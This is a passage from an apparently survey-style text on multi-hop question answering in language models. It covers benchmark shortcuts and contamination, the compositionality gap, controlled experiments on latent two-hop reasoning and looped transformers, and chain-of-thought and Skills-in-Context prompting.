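Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent such shortcuts when writing the questions for *MuSiQue*. In their simple model, a system gets each hop right with probability $p$ and can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability $r$. If the hops are independent, performing all $k$ succeeds with probability at most $p^k$, while skipping to the last succeeds with probability $r$ regardless of $k$. With $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.7$, performing every hop is the better strategy for two hops ($0.9^2 = 0.81$) but the worse one for four ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). Adding hops to a question that has this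 shortcut therefore increases the advantage of taking it, and a good benchmark needs $r < p^k$.

MuSiQue's condition for a good question uses a trained question-answering model $M$. Let $q_i$ be a sub-question with answer $a_i$, and $C$ the supplied text. The condition has two parts:

$$M(q_i^{\text{masked}}; C) \neq a_i \qquad M(q_i; \varnothing) \neq a_i$$

MuSiQue sets two conditions for its sub-questions. The model should fail on any sub-question that depends on an earlier answer when that answer is masked, and it should fail on any sub-question when it has no text. For example, the second sub-question of "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", which becomes "Who succeeded ___?" when masked. If the model can still pick out Hifikepunye Pohamba from the paragraphs, the first hop is unnecessary.

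Trivedi and colleagues took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and removed those that looked faulty. They then looked for pairs in which the second question mentions a named entity that is the answer to the first. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed the masking test. They applied the no-text test only to the first questions, and 74.5% passed. From the surviving pairs they built chains and branching structures of two to four hops, and crowd workers turned each into one natural question. The final dataset has 24,814 questions, each with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are paragraphs that answer other single-hop questions, so a model cannot recognise the useful paragraphs by their style.

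They also made sure that the training set shared no sub-questions, intermediate answers or supporting paragraphs with the sets used for evaluation. This turned out to matter even more than the filter, as the F1 scores for three versions of the dataset show:

| Version | Model that reads one paragraph | Model that never sees the question | Model that reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
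| Without the filter | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| With an ordinary random split | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

With a random split, a model could score 69.5 without the question. It could only have relied on paragraphs and answers memorised in training.

MuSiQue is a clear improvement on HotpotQA, where the one-paragraph model scored 64.8 with the same amount of training data, but some shortcuts probably remain. The model that read all the paragraphs scored about 42 on two-, three- and four-hop questions, as the simple model predicts for a system that goes straight to the final answer without working through the earlier hops. A model that answered the sub-questions one by one scored 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1 respectively, a decline much closer to $p^k$.

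The filter can also remove only the shortcuts that its own model can find, and that model, Longformer, was small by later standards. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has an F1 above 26 on MuSiQue without any documents, so it must already know some of the facts.

### Facts the model already knows

One remedy is to edit existing questions. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) describes CofCA, for which people rewrote questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar benchmark to remove facts that models might have memorised. Such edits are hard to keep consistent. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, which would also mean editing Beethoven's article so that the two could not have met.

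PhantomWiki avoids the problem of memorisation by generating a new fictional world for each evaluation. A program generates family trees, assigns friendships at random, and gives everyone a date of birth, a job and a hobby. Fixed templates turn these facts into short articles. A grammar nests relations to produce questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?", and a logic program finds every correct answer. Because the articles mention only immediate relatives, finding a nephew takes two steps, first finding a sibling and then the sibling's son.

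Gong and colleagues chose not to have a language model write PhantomWiki's articles because Llama-3.3-70B introduced factual errors when they tried it. *StressEval* (2026) uses a language model to write HotpotQA-style two-hop questions, instructing it to invent every name and draw the two hops from different passages. This produces more natural text than templates do, but unlike PhantomWiki, it does not guarantee that the answers are correct.

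In PhantomWiki worlds of 50 people, where all the articles fitted in the prompt, the best F1 scores were 52.4 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 50.7 for GPT-4o. With 500 people, they fell to 19.7 and 41.0. These scores are averages across questions of varying difficulty. The models were nearly perfect on the easiest questions and got worse with each additional step. Both models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

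A low score in an invented world is also hard to interpret because, as Gu and colleagues observe, the reasoning may be too difficult or the model may lack background knowledge it normally relies on. SynthWorlds therefore has two versions of the same world. One uses real names from Wikidata, a public database, and the other replaces them, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Related names stay connected, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, and all dates move by the same number of years. Gu and colleagues told a language model that the names were disguised, asked it to identify the subject of each page, and removed every page whose subject it guessed correctly.

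Each version has 6,290 documents and the same 1,200 multi-hop questions. The F1 scores of two models show where real names help:

| Setting | GPT-5-mini, real names | GPT-5-mini, invented names | gpt-oss-120b, real names | gpt-oss-120b, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 43.5 | 22.1 |
| Searching and reasoning in turn | 54.3 | 38.1 | 38.3 | 23.6 |
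| All necessary documents supplied, with distractors | 88.1 | 90.1 | 73.6 | 82.8 |

Without documents, the questions with invented names are almost impossible, as expected. A single search raises both scores but leaves a large difference between them. When the model has all the documents it needs, the difference disappears or reverses. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts about real people can distract a model from the text provided. So in this test, knowledge of the real world mainly helped models find the right documents. It did not help them combine the information in those documents, which GPT-5-mini could do about equally well with names it had never seen.

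In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to search invented articles from PhantomWiki worlds, rewarding each correct answer, and then tested them on other benchmarks. All four models improved on both versions of SynthWorlds. Kabra and colleagues say that this training closes the gap between scores on real and invented names, whereas training on real facts preserves or widens it. Their results support the first claim for the two Qwen models, whose gaps shrank from about 8 points to roughly zero. However, the gap narrowed only from 4.8 to 3.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B, and it widened from 7.0 to 8.4 for Phi-4-mini.

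In the same experiments, models learned a new shortcut. Some training questions identified people by attributes so rare that copying the whole question into the search box was enough to find the right article. The models stopped breaking questions into steps, and their performance on real questions suffered. Invented facts keep a model from relying on memory, but they don't prevent this shortcut. A newly generated world also contains the same kinds of question as earlier ones. PhantomWiki's grammar is public, so a developer can train a model on thousands of other worlds built from it, as Kabra and colleagues did openly.

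### Known parts, larger questions

*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) tests whether pretrained language models can handle new combinations of familiar parts. This ability is called systematicity, and it requires an agent that understands some complex expressions to also understand the others that can be built from the same parts in the same ways. The models translate questions into queries for DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Two example questions are "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" and "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" Together, they contain everything a model needs to translate a third question, which asks who is both married to Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama.

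Schmidt and colleagues found large patterns of this kind in DBpedia and wrote questions for each pattern and for all its connected pieces. The smaller questions are for training and the larger ones for testing. A training question can contain up to 75% of the links in the full pattern in the easy set, 50% in the medium set and 25% in the hard set, but the training questions always include some with two links, to show how links combine.

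The table shows the best average F1 on the test questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Parts in the prompt" means that the prompt also contained up to ten solved questions that together covered every part of the new one.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Few-shot prompting, parts in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
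| Fine-tuning, parts in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The few-shot scores in the first row are weak evidence about composition, because the models often got the individual parts wrong. On the hard set, the best few-shot method had an F1 of 0.51 even on questions with a single link. A DBpedia query must use the exact names of DBpedia's relations, and a model can interpret a question correctly but still get those names wrong.

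Fine-tuning gives a fairer test. The best fine-tuned model, GPT-4o-mini, scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on its training questions, so it had learned the parts, but it still did badly on the larger questions. Schmidt and colleagues calculated a stricter score, in which a correct answer counts only if the model also got every smaller question inside it right, and a wrong answer counts against the model only if it had answered smaller questions that covered all the parts. No method scored above 0.31 on this measure without the parts in the prompt.

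CompoST is also a length split, because its test questions are always larger than its training questions. Keysers and colleagues found that length can hurt accuracy beyond the effect of new compounds, so a model that can recombine parts in questions of a familiar size might fail on CompoST only because the questions are larger. The models tested are also old, and the best ones, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, are both from 2024.

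### What a split cannot guarantee

Schmidt and colleagues tested systematicity rather than productivity, the ability to understand expressions one has never seen, because it is so hard to tell which expressions a pretrained model has already seen.

For the same reason, the compound divergence of a split means less for a pretrained model. An experimenter can calculate it for the fine-tuning data or the exemplars but not for an unknown pretraining corpus, where a little exposure to a compound can greatly reduce the divergence. In the two-compound example, the divergence was 0.87 when training lacked the compound that made up 90% of the test. If pretraining had supplied that compound in 1% of the examples, the divergence would be 0.30.

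Published benchmarks also get into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that this contamination worsened sharply within a month and now extends to base models, which have had only pretraining. Generating new worlds protects against leaked answers, though Gong and colleagues left tests of PhantomWiki's resistance to contamination for later work. To be sure that a type of question is new to the model, researchers have to control the training data, as in experiments where they choose which people appear in composed facts.

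## Answering directly, with no written steps

The simplest way to prompt a model is to ask the question and take the first thing it writes as the answer. With this method, the model has to find the bridge entity and use it before writing anything, whether the prompt is zero-shot or few-shot.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates the model's internal representation of every token, and the top layer's output determines the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. For the Johansson question, some layers must retrieve her birth year, 1984, and later layers must use it to find the host country. If the model writes "1984" first, the year becomes part of its input and it can use the full stack for the second lookup, instead of only the layers that remain after the first.

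The Johansson question requires a model to recall both facts from its weights, whereas CommaQA supplies the facts in the prompt. To answer a CommaQA question directly, a model must find the right sentences among many irrelevant ones, often for several people and films at once, without writing down the intermediate lists. Most research on direct answering concerns recall, which is quite a different task from finding facts in a prompt.

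### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022. It is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it all answers correctly. If $H$ is the number of questions whose sub-questions are all right, and $W$ is the number of those for which the whole question is right too, then

$$\text{compositionality gap} = 1 - \frac{W}{H}$$

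Suppose a model attempts 100 two-hop questions. It gets both sub-questions right for 80 of them, and the whole question right for 48 of those 80. The gap is $1 - 48/80$, or 40%. If it gets five of the other 20 questions right, its accuracy is 53%, but the gap is still 40%. Those five answers look like shortcuts or lucky guesses, since the model got at least one sub-question wrong in each case.

This measure differs from the generalisation gap. It compares a model's performance on a question with its performance on the parts of that question, and the combination of those parts need not be new.

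In the original experiment, as described in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed to combine facts that they could recall separately. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters. A larger model usually knows more single facts as well, so the gap narrows only if $W$ grows proportionally faster than $H$. Press and colleagues also proposed a remedy, self-ask prompting, in which the model poses and answers its own sub-questions.

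Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models with 18 tasks, including arithmetic and translation as well as factual recall. One task gives a book title and asks for the author's year of birth, so the correct answer for *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* is 1971, when John Boyne was born. Each prompt had ten examples of the same task, with no reasoning. On four representative tasks, the gap fell from 72% to 39% between the 1-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, and from 74% to 49% between the 1-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. Size helped in both families, but with diminishing returns, and Llama 3's gap did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

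The gap depends heavily on the questions. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, it ranged from 20% to 100% across the 18 tasks. It also depends on how the questions are worded. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B answered every sub-question of 20 two-hop chains correctly but only 12 of the composed questions, a gap of 40%. With another phrasing it answered 14 correctly, a gap of 30%. When the small models in that study erred, they typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

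Shortcuts, such as the association between Johansson's name and "United States", can make the gap look too small. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models sometimes answered two-hop questions correctly despite failing on the sub-questions. When they answered the sub-questions correctly, they still failed on up to 18% of the two-hop questions.

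### Why two known facts can fail to combine

Researchers can rule out shortcuts more thoroughly by training a model from scratch on invented facts. Karmim and colleagues wrote short biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They trained small GPT-2 models on these biographies. A two-hop question asks, for example, when someone's closest friend was born, without naming the friend.

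They divided the people into two groups, with no friendships or enmities between the groups. The training text for the "exposed" group could include sentences that combined two facts, while the "held-out" people appeared only in ordinary biographies. A model trained on biographies alone and fine-tuned on single-hop questions answered 97% of single-hop questions about held-out people correctly, but only 1% of two-hop questions.

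Karmim and colleagues next added combined facts about the exposed people, some as sentences and some as triples (records of a subject, a relation and an object). They named the bridge in some versions and left it out of others. They fine-tuned on two-hop questions covering three-quarters of the exposed people and tested on the rest. The table gives exact-match percentages for GPT-2.

| Combined facts added for exposed people | Exposed, two-hop | Held-out, one-hop | Held-out, two-hop |
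|---|---|---|---|
| None, only single facts as triples | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Sentences that omit the bridge | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Triples that omit the bridge | 71 | 40 | 1 |
| Sentences and triples, with and without the bridge | 76 | 82 | 1 |

Text that named the bridge did not help by itself, probably because the model could predict the birthday from the friend's name without having to work out who the friend was. After training on text that omitted the bridge, the model could answer new questions about exposed people, but not about anyone else. In some rows the model had also forgotten many single facts about the held-out people, which would explain part of the failure but not all of it. When Karmim and colleagues repeated the triples experiment with a Llama-style model, it kept 99% of the single facts about held-out people but still answered only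 1% of the two-hop questions about them correctly.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must meet people in combined facts during pretraining before it can reason about them in this way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, narrow down this requirement. They trained an eight-layer transformer on abstract symbols that stood for entities and relations. The model saw every fact individually, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. They then tested it on new pairs of facts:

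| Fact used for the first hop | Fact used for the second hop | Result on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in two-hop questions | Seen in two-hop questions | Perfect after long training |
| Seen only alone | Seen in two-hop questions | Improves later in training |
| Seen in two-hop questions | Seen only alone | Near chance |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance |

Success therefore depends mainly on whether the model was trained on two-hop questions that use the second fact. The held-out people in Karmim and colleagues' experiment correspond to the last row, since none of their facts had appeared in combination. That experiment could not show that the problem is much smaller when only the first fact is missing from the two-hop training questions.

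Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to which layers look up each fact. When the model learns a single fact, such as who Ann's employer is, its lower layers find the employer and its upper layers only turn that result into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers identify Ann, so the upper layers have to look up her employer, which they never learned to do for that fact. As evidence, a linear formula reproduced the upper layers' computation almost perfectly on single facts but not on two-hop questions. Training the upper layers further on the single facts, presented as internal representations instead of words, greatly improved the two failing cases without any more two-hop examples.

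A looped transformer avoids the problem by using the same layers more than once. The second pass can look up any fact the first pass could, because the weights are identical. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this with 40,000 invented facts, 5% of which they kept out of all two-hop training questions. Ordinary four-layer and eight-layer models never learned to combine the withheld facts. A model that ran four layers twice did learn to combine them, and one that ran them four times learned faster. Zhang and colleagues' model also generalised in all four cases when its upper and lower halves shared weights.

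These results conflict with a broad reading of Karmim and colleagues' conclusion. Practice in combining a fact with others seems necessary for ordinary transformers trained in this way, but not for every network that answers without writing steps. Looping does not fully solve the problem, however. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped model learned all its training questions but still composed facts imperfectly, especially those it had not practised combining, even though it had found the bridge before the second loop began.

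Pretrained models show a similar pattern. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, but not with another invented one. Zhang and colleagues' account would explain this if the real fact supplied the second hop, because ordinary text probably gives a model practice in using well-known facts as the second hop.

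Khandelwal and Pavlick found more mixed evidence when they looked for the bridge inside Llama 3 3B by translating each layer's internal state into the words it most resembled. When the model was given an English word and produced the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite usually appeared in the intermediate layers. But when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared, even when the answer was right. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the bridge was visible ($r^2 = 0.22$).

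In the experiments with invented facts, a correct answer without a visible bridge is a sign of memorisation. Kohli and colleagues saw this early in training, before their model could handle new pairs. Memorisation is a less certain explanation for Llama 3, because nobody controlled what it saw about films and dates in training. The model could have learned a direct association between a film and the year, or it could represent the director in a form that the method misses. Across the studies, finding the bridge is not enough to answer correctly. Kohli and colleagues' ordinary transformer found it even for the withheld facts, but then failed at the second hop.

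### What the models of 2025 and 2026 can do

Much larger models now answer some two-hop questions directly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built questions from facts that models already know. The questions have so many possible answers that guessing the most likely one scores below 5%. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did better, particularly when the prompt included "filler", a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute, but no extra layers or useful text.

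| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4. Yet Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the questions when it could reason in writing, so its compositionality gap on the two-hop questions must have been about 70% or more. This does not show that Opus 4.5 is worse than Llama 3, because Llama 3's gap of 39% came from different tasks. These included questions about countries' capitals, which have fewer plausible answers and allow more shortcuts.

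The Gemini scores call for some caution because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt therefore wrote the start of its reply and counted any response that still came back with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the results.

Greenblatt also tested questions that require two facts but no chain, such as the sum of an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When he asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, the scores dropped to 7.3% and 36.0%. The models could recall two facts and add them, but they usually failed to use the result for one more lookup. The controlled studies found the same weakness.

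In September 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, reported a large improvement. He gave 24 questions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, told them to answer immediately, and checked that OpenAI's system recorded no reasoning tokens. One set of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain capital's international airport is named, and each version of the question describes that capital less directly than the one before:

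| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might guess the surname without identifying the city. But Astra's accuracy fell as the description of the city got longer, so it cannot have relied on that alone. Subramani estimates that when some of the facts are fairly obscure, Astra can manage roughly four or five hops and Sol roughly two or three. He wrote the questions himself and repeated each one many times, so the percentages measure how reliably a model answers a particular question, not what share of such questions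 it can answer.

Looping may be part of the reason. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI has begun to use recurrent depth, another name for looping. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, considers this highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it, and he attributes most of Astra's general strength to better training methods and data. The controlled studies make looping a plausible explanation for Astra's multi-hop results in particular, but nobody outside OpenAI can separate its effect from that of better training without a version of Astra that lacks looping.

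The recent scores are compatible with the results of Karmim and colleagues, whose largest model had 774 million parameters. Nobel laureates and chemical elements appear in many combinations on the web, so a frontier model's training has probably involved using many of the relevant facts as second hops. The scores do show that failure to combine known facts is not a fixed limit on direct answering, although models are still far less reliable than when they write out their steps.

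### When the prompt supplies the facts

Karmim and colleagues say that models' failures to combine remembered facts do not extend to facts given in the prompt. This seems right for strong models and neatly organised facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop (for example, the physics laureate for each year) and repeated the question and the tables. Without writing any steps, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Greenblatt points out that this requires only exact text matching. The same model does badly when it has to recall the facts, so the number of hops cannot be its main obstacle on two- and three-hop questions.

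Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. The test gave each model three people's birth years and three statements, each linking another person's birth year to one of theirs. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob shares her birth year, the model should complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987. Guessing among the three years would succeed a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, with about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

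These were base models, with no training after pretraining, so the results may understate what models of the same size can do after further training. Even so, the results contradict the idea that supplying the facts is enough for a model to answer correctly.

CommaQA is harder than either test in some ways, since most of its facts are irrelevant and its intermediate answers are lists. But writing the answer as a list also helps a little. The model makes a new forward pass for the next award after writing the first, so it doesn't have to follow every branch before it starts to answer.

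### What plain exemplars add

Plain exemplars give the answer to a question but not the bridge. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's experiment, large gaps remained even though all ten exemplars used the same combination the model then had to perform. Demonstrating a combination is evidently not enough to ensure that a model can carry it out.

Exemplars can still raise scores for other reasons. On Greenblatt's sums of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with no exemplars. Repeating the question five times raised this to 84.7%, and adding ten exemplars as well raised it only to 85.7%. Greenblatt does not know why repetition helps. Since it can almost entirely replace the exemplars, they probably do not help on this task by teaching the model how to combine facts.

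The best evidence on new combinations comes from older models. Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, tested semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal query or command. They used SCAN, CFQ and GeoQuery, a set of questions with matching database queries. SCAN and CFQ had splits with high compound divergence, and GeoQuery had a split by query pattern. For the familiar condition, the exemplars came from the same side of the split as the test question. For the new condition, they came from the other side. If $F$ is the average accuracy on familiar combinations and $N$ the average on new ones, the relative gap is

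$$\frac{F - N}{F}$$

A fall from 40% to 20% and a fall from 4% to 2% both give a relative gap of 50%. Hosseini and colleagues also chose exemplars that together contained as many of the test question's words and query symbols as possible, so that unfamiliar words or symbols would not explain the errors.

On GeoQuery, larger models had smaller relative gaps in all four model families tested. On the other two sets, SCAN and CFQ, only OpenAI's Codex, which was trained on a lot of program code, exceeded 1% accuracy. The two Codex models had similar relative gaps on SCAN, even though the larger one averaged 16% accuracy on new combinations and the smaller one 2%.

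Increasing the number of exemplars from one to ten reduced Codex's relative gap on CFQ and GeoQuery but increased it on SCAN. Differences in how many of the necessary parts the exemplars contained may explain this. A single exemplar from the other side of the split contained 54% of them on CFQ and 75% on GeoQuery, about five percentage points less than one from the same side, but ten exemplars contained all of them in both conditions. On SCAN, a single exemplar contained about 69% in either condition, so there was no such difference to remove. Some of the apparent improvement in handling new combinations may therefore have come from showing the models missing parts.

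## Writing the steps in one response

Chain-of-thought exemplars include the bridge entity, which plain exemplars leave out. A model that imitates chain-of-thought exemplars writes its own intermediate answers and then the final one in a single response.

### How written steps help

A plain exemplar is a pair $(Q, A)$, a question and its answer. Khot and colleagues write a chain-of-thought exemplar as $(Q, (T_1, \ldots, T_k), A)$, where each $T_i$ is a step of reasoning. Given a new question, the model generates the steps in order and then the answer. Leaving out the exemplars, which stay the same throughout, the probability of a particular response is

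$$p(T_1 \mid Q) \times p(T_2 \mid Q, T_1) \times \cdots \times p(A \mid Q, T_1, \ldots, T_k)$$

Each term depends on everything written so far, so the bridge entity becomes part of the input for the next hop.

Writing out the steps avoids the main obstacle to direct answering in the experiments with invented facts, which was that the layers left after the model found the bridge often could not perform the second lookup. A written bridge enters at the bottom layer like any other word, so the second hop becomes an ordinary single-hop question.

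Writing the steps also allows a longer computation. A transformer with $L$ layers that answers immediately has to finish every hop within those $L$ layers. If it writes $n$ tokens first, the computation can pass through up to $L(n+1)$ layers in sequence, because each token it writes becomes input to the first layer.

The drawback is that a written mistake becomes input too, so an error in an early step can spoil the steps after it.

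### A CommaQA exemplar

Khot and colleagues' chain-of-thought exemplars for CommaQA each start with the facts of a small invented world. One world has 44 facts, and its question is "What awards have the actors of the Erowid winning movies received?" The reasoning uses eight of the facts:

| Text of the exemplar | Lookup |
|---|---|
| "The movies that won the Erowid award are Dewbar and Caudacite." | award → movies |
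| "Wetherality was an actor in Dewbar." | movie → actors |
| "Lougerière and Gigabut acted in Caudacite." | movie → actors |
| Three short sentences: Wetherality and Lougerière each won the Aniconder, and Gigabut won the Trifogation. | people → awards |
| "So the answer is", followed by the two awards as a list | |

A plain exemplar gives only the answer, which would fit a question about directors equally well because the directors of the two films have won the same awards as the actors. The written steps show that the question is about actors.

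The closing phrase also matters, because a simple text pattern uses it to find the answer. A model that reasons correctly but words its conclusion differently can be marked wrong. When Khot and colleagues had a language model extract the answers instead, chain-of-thought scores rose from 78 to 95 on one set of maths problems and from 36 to 50.6 on another. Low chain-of-thought scores from that period can therefore partly reflect formatting.

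### Why the exemplars may carry over poorly

Suppose the new question asks for the awards of the directors of Hallowcock-winning movies. The Erowid exemplar is the closest match, but the model must replace the exemplar's second step with a lookup from each film to its director. None of the four exemplars in the printed prompt shows this lookup. Only one uses the directing relation, and it goes from a person to that person's films.

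Khot and colleagues' explanation is that each exemplar has to demonstrate both the order of the steps and how to carry out each one. A few multi-hop exemplars contain few examples of any one kind of lookup. In CommaQA, they found that most errors came from answering single-hop questions wrongly, and that chain-of-thought prompting produced more of these errors than separate prompts did. This suggests that reading the facts was a bigger problem than planning the steps.

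Prompt space was also limited, because a standard CommaQA world can take up more than 2,000 tokens by itself. Khot and colleagues therefore made smaller versions of both splits to fit at least four exemplars into a prompt for OpenAI's text-davinci-002. All four exemplars in the printed prompt have three hops and ask about awards. The prompt omits the benchmark's two familiar two-hop patterns, which ask for films by country. The separate prompt for splitting questions needs no facts, so it has room for all six patterns.

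As a result, even the ordinary test split included some combinations that were not in the printed chain-of-thought prompt. If the smaller version kept the original equal shares, these made up about a third of the questions. Current models accept far longer prompts, so this limit no longer applies.

Spelling out more steps does not always help either. To reverse lists, Khot and colleagues wrote the entire procedure of splitting, reversing and rejoining as one chain of thought. This failed, and they attribute the failure to the prompt becoming too long and convoluted.

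### Skills-in-Context prompting

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Skills-in-Context*, tried to strengthen chain-of-thought prompting while keeping everything in one response. Their prompt has three parts:

1. A list of basic skills, each with a name, a short description and some examples.
2. A few exemplars, usually two, in which the steps name the skills they use.
3. The new question.

In a simple task, the model has to join the last letters of several words, using one skill to list the words and another to find a word's last letter. With exemplars of at most two words, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 got 98% of 12-word lists right this way, compared with 31% using chain-of-thought prompting.

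The CommaQA prompt lists two skills. The first, `decompose_qa`, is splitting a complex question into sub-questions, illustrated with one three-hop and one two-hop question. The second, `answer_simple_question`, is answering a single-hop question from a passage. It comes with seven examples, most of which copy out the relevant facts before giving the answer. An exemplar then combines the two skills to find the films that people from Stridery acted in:

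1. Using `decompose_qa`, split the question into "Who is from the country Stridery?" and "Which movies did [A1] act in?", where [A1] stands for the first answer.
2. Using `answer_simple_question`, copy the fact that Gastrat grew up in Stridery and record Gastrat as A1.
3. For each person in A1, answer the second sub-question in the same way. Gastrat acted in Partnershipmaker, Nilitude and Warpstone.
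4. Merge the lists and give the answer.

This exemplar sets out the plan before using any facts, unlike those of Khot and colleagues. The prompt also includes separate examples of splitting a question and of answering single-hop questions from a passage. These add little length, because the splitting examples need no passage and the seven single-hop examples share one. None of the seven is about who directed a film, however, so the model would still have to adapt the examples to answer the Hallowcock question.

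Chen and colleagues print ChatGPT's response to a question about films written by people from Poquet. This combination is not among the six familiar patterns, but ChatGPT split the question correctly, found both people and gave the right three films. However, it overlooked that the passage lists Haldron, one of the two, as a writer of Tetroxidine. This did not affect the score, because the other person had also written Tetroxidine and so the film still made the final list.

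Chen and colleagues argue that early errors are less likely to spread when a model writes all the steps in one response than when it uses separate calls. In their example, Decomposed Prompting finds only one of two people from a country and so misses two films, while Skills-in-Context finds both people. But the original error was misreading the passage, and a model that misread it within a single response would probably miss the same films. One example cannot show which method makes such errors less often.

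Most of Chen and colleagues' tasks also test whether a model can solve larger versions of the problems in its exemplars, such as adding seven-digit numbers after seeing two- and three-digit sums. This is narrower than testing new combinations. CommaQA and SCAN are more relevant here. On SCAN, ChatGPT scored 72.5% with chain-of-thought prompting and 100% with Skills-in-Context.

### Which part of the prompt matters

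To find out what the skill list and the skill names contribute, Chen and colleagues removed each in turn. They used a task in which the model picks numbers from a sequence to get the highest possible sum, without picking two neighbours. For 3, 2, 1, 5, the best choice is 3 and 5, with a sum of 8. The exemplars work from right to left. If $a_i$ is the $i$th number and $D_i$ the best sum available from that position onwards, then

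$$D_i = \max(D_{i+1},\; a_i + D_{i+2},\; 0)$$

The values for this sequence, from right to left, are 5, 5, 7 and 8. The table gives accuracy on sequences of eight numbers, in percent:

| | Steps do not name skills | Steps name skills |
|---|---|---|
| **No skill list** | 72 (chain-of-thought) | 94 |
| **Skill list** | 82 | 98 (full method) |

Naming the skills in the steps matters more than listing them. Removing the names lowers the full method's score by 16 points, while removing the list lowers it by only four. The comparison with chain-of-thought is less exact because the chain-of-thought prompt had more exemplars and its steps came from an earlier paper.

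Chen and colleagues label these scores as ChatGPT's, but the ablation may have used GPT-4. In their main results for the same task, ChatGPT scores 55.5 with chain-of-thought prompting and 92 with the full method, while GPT-4 scores 72 and 98.

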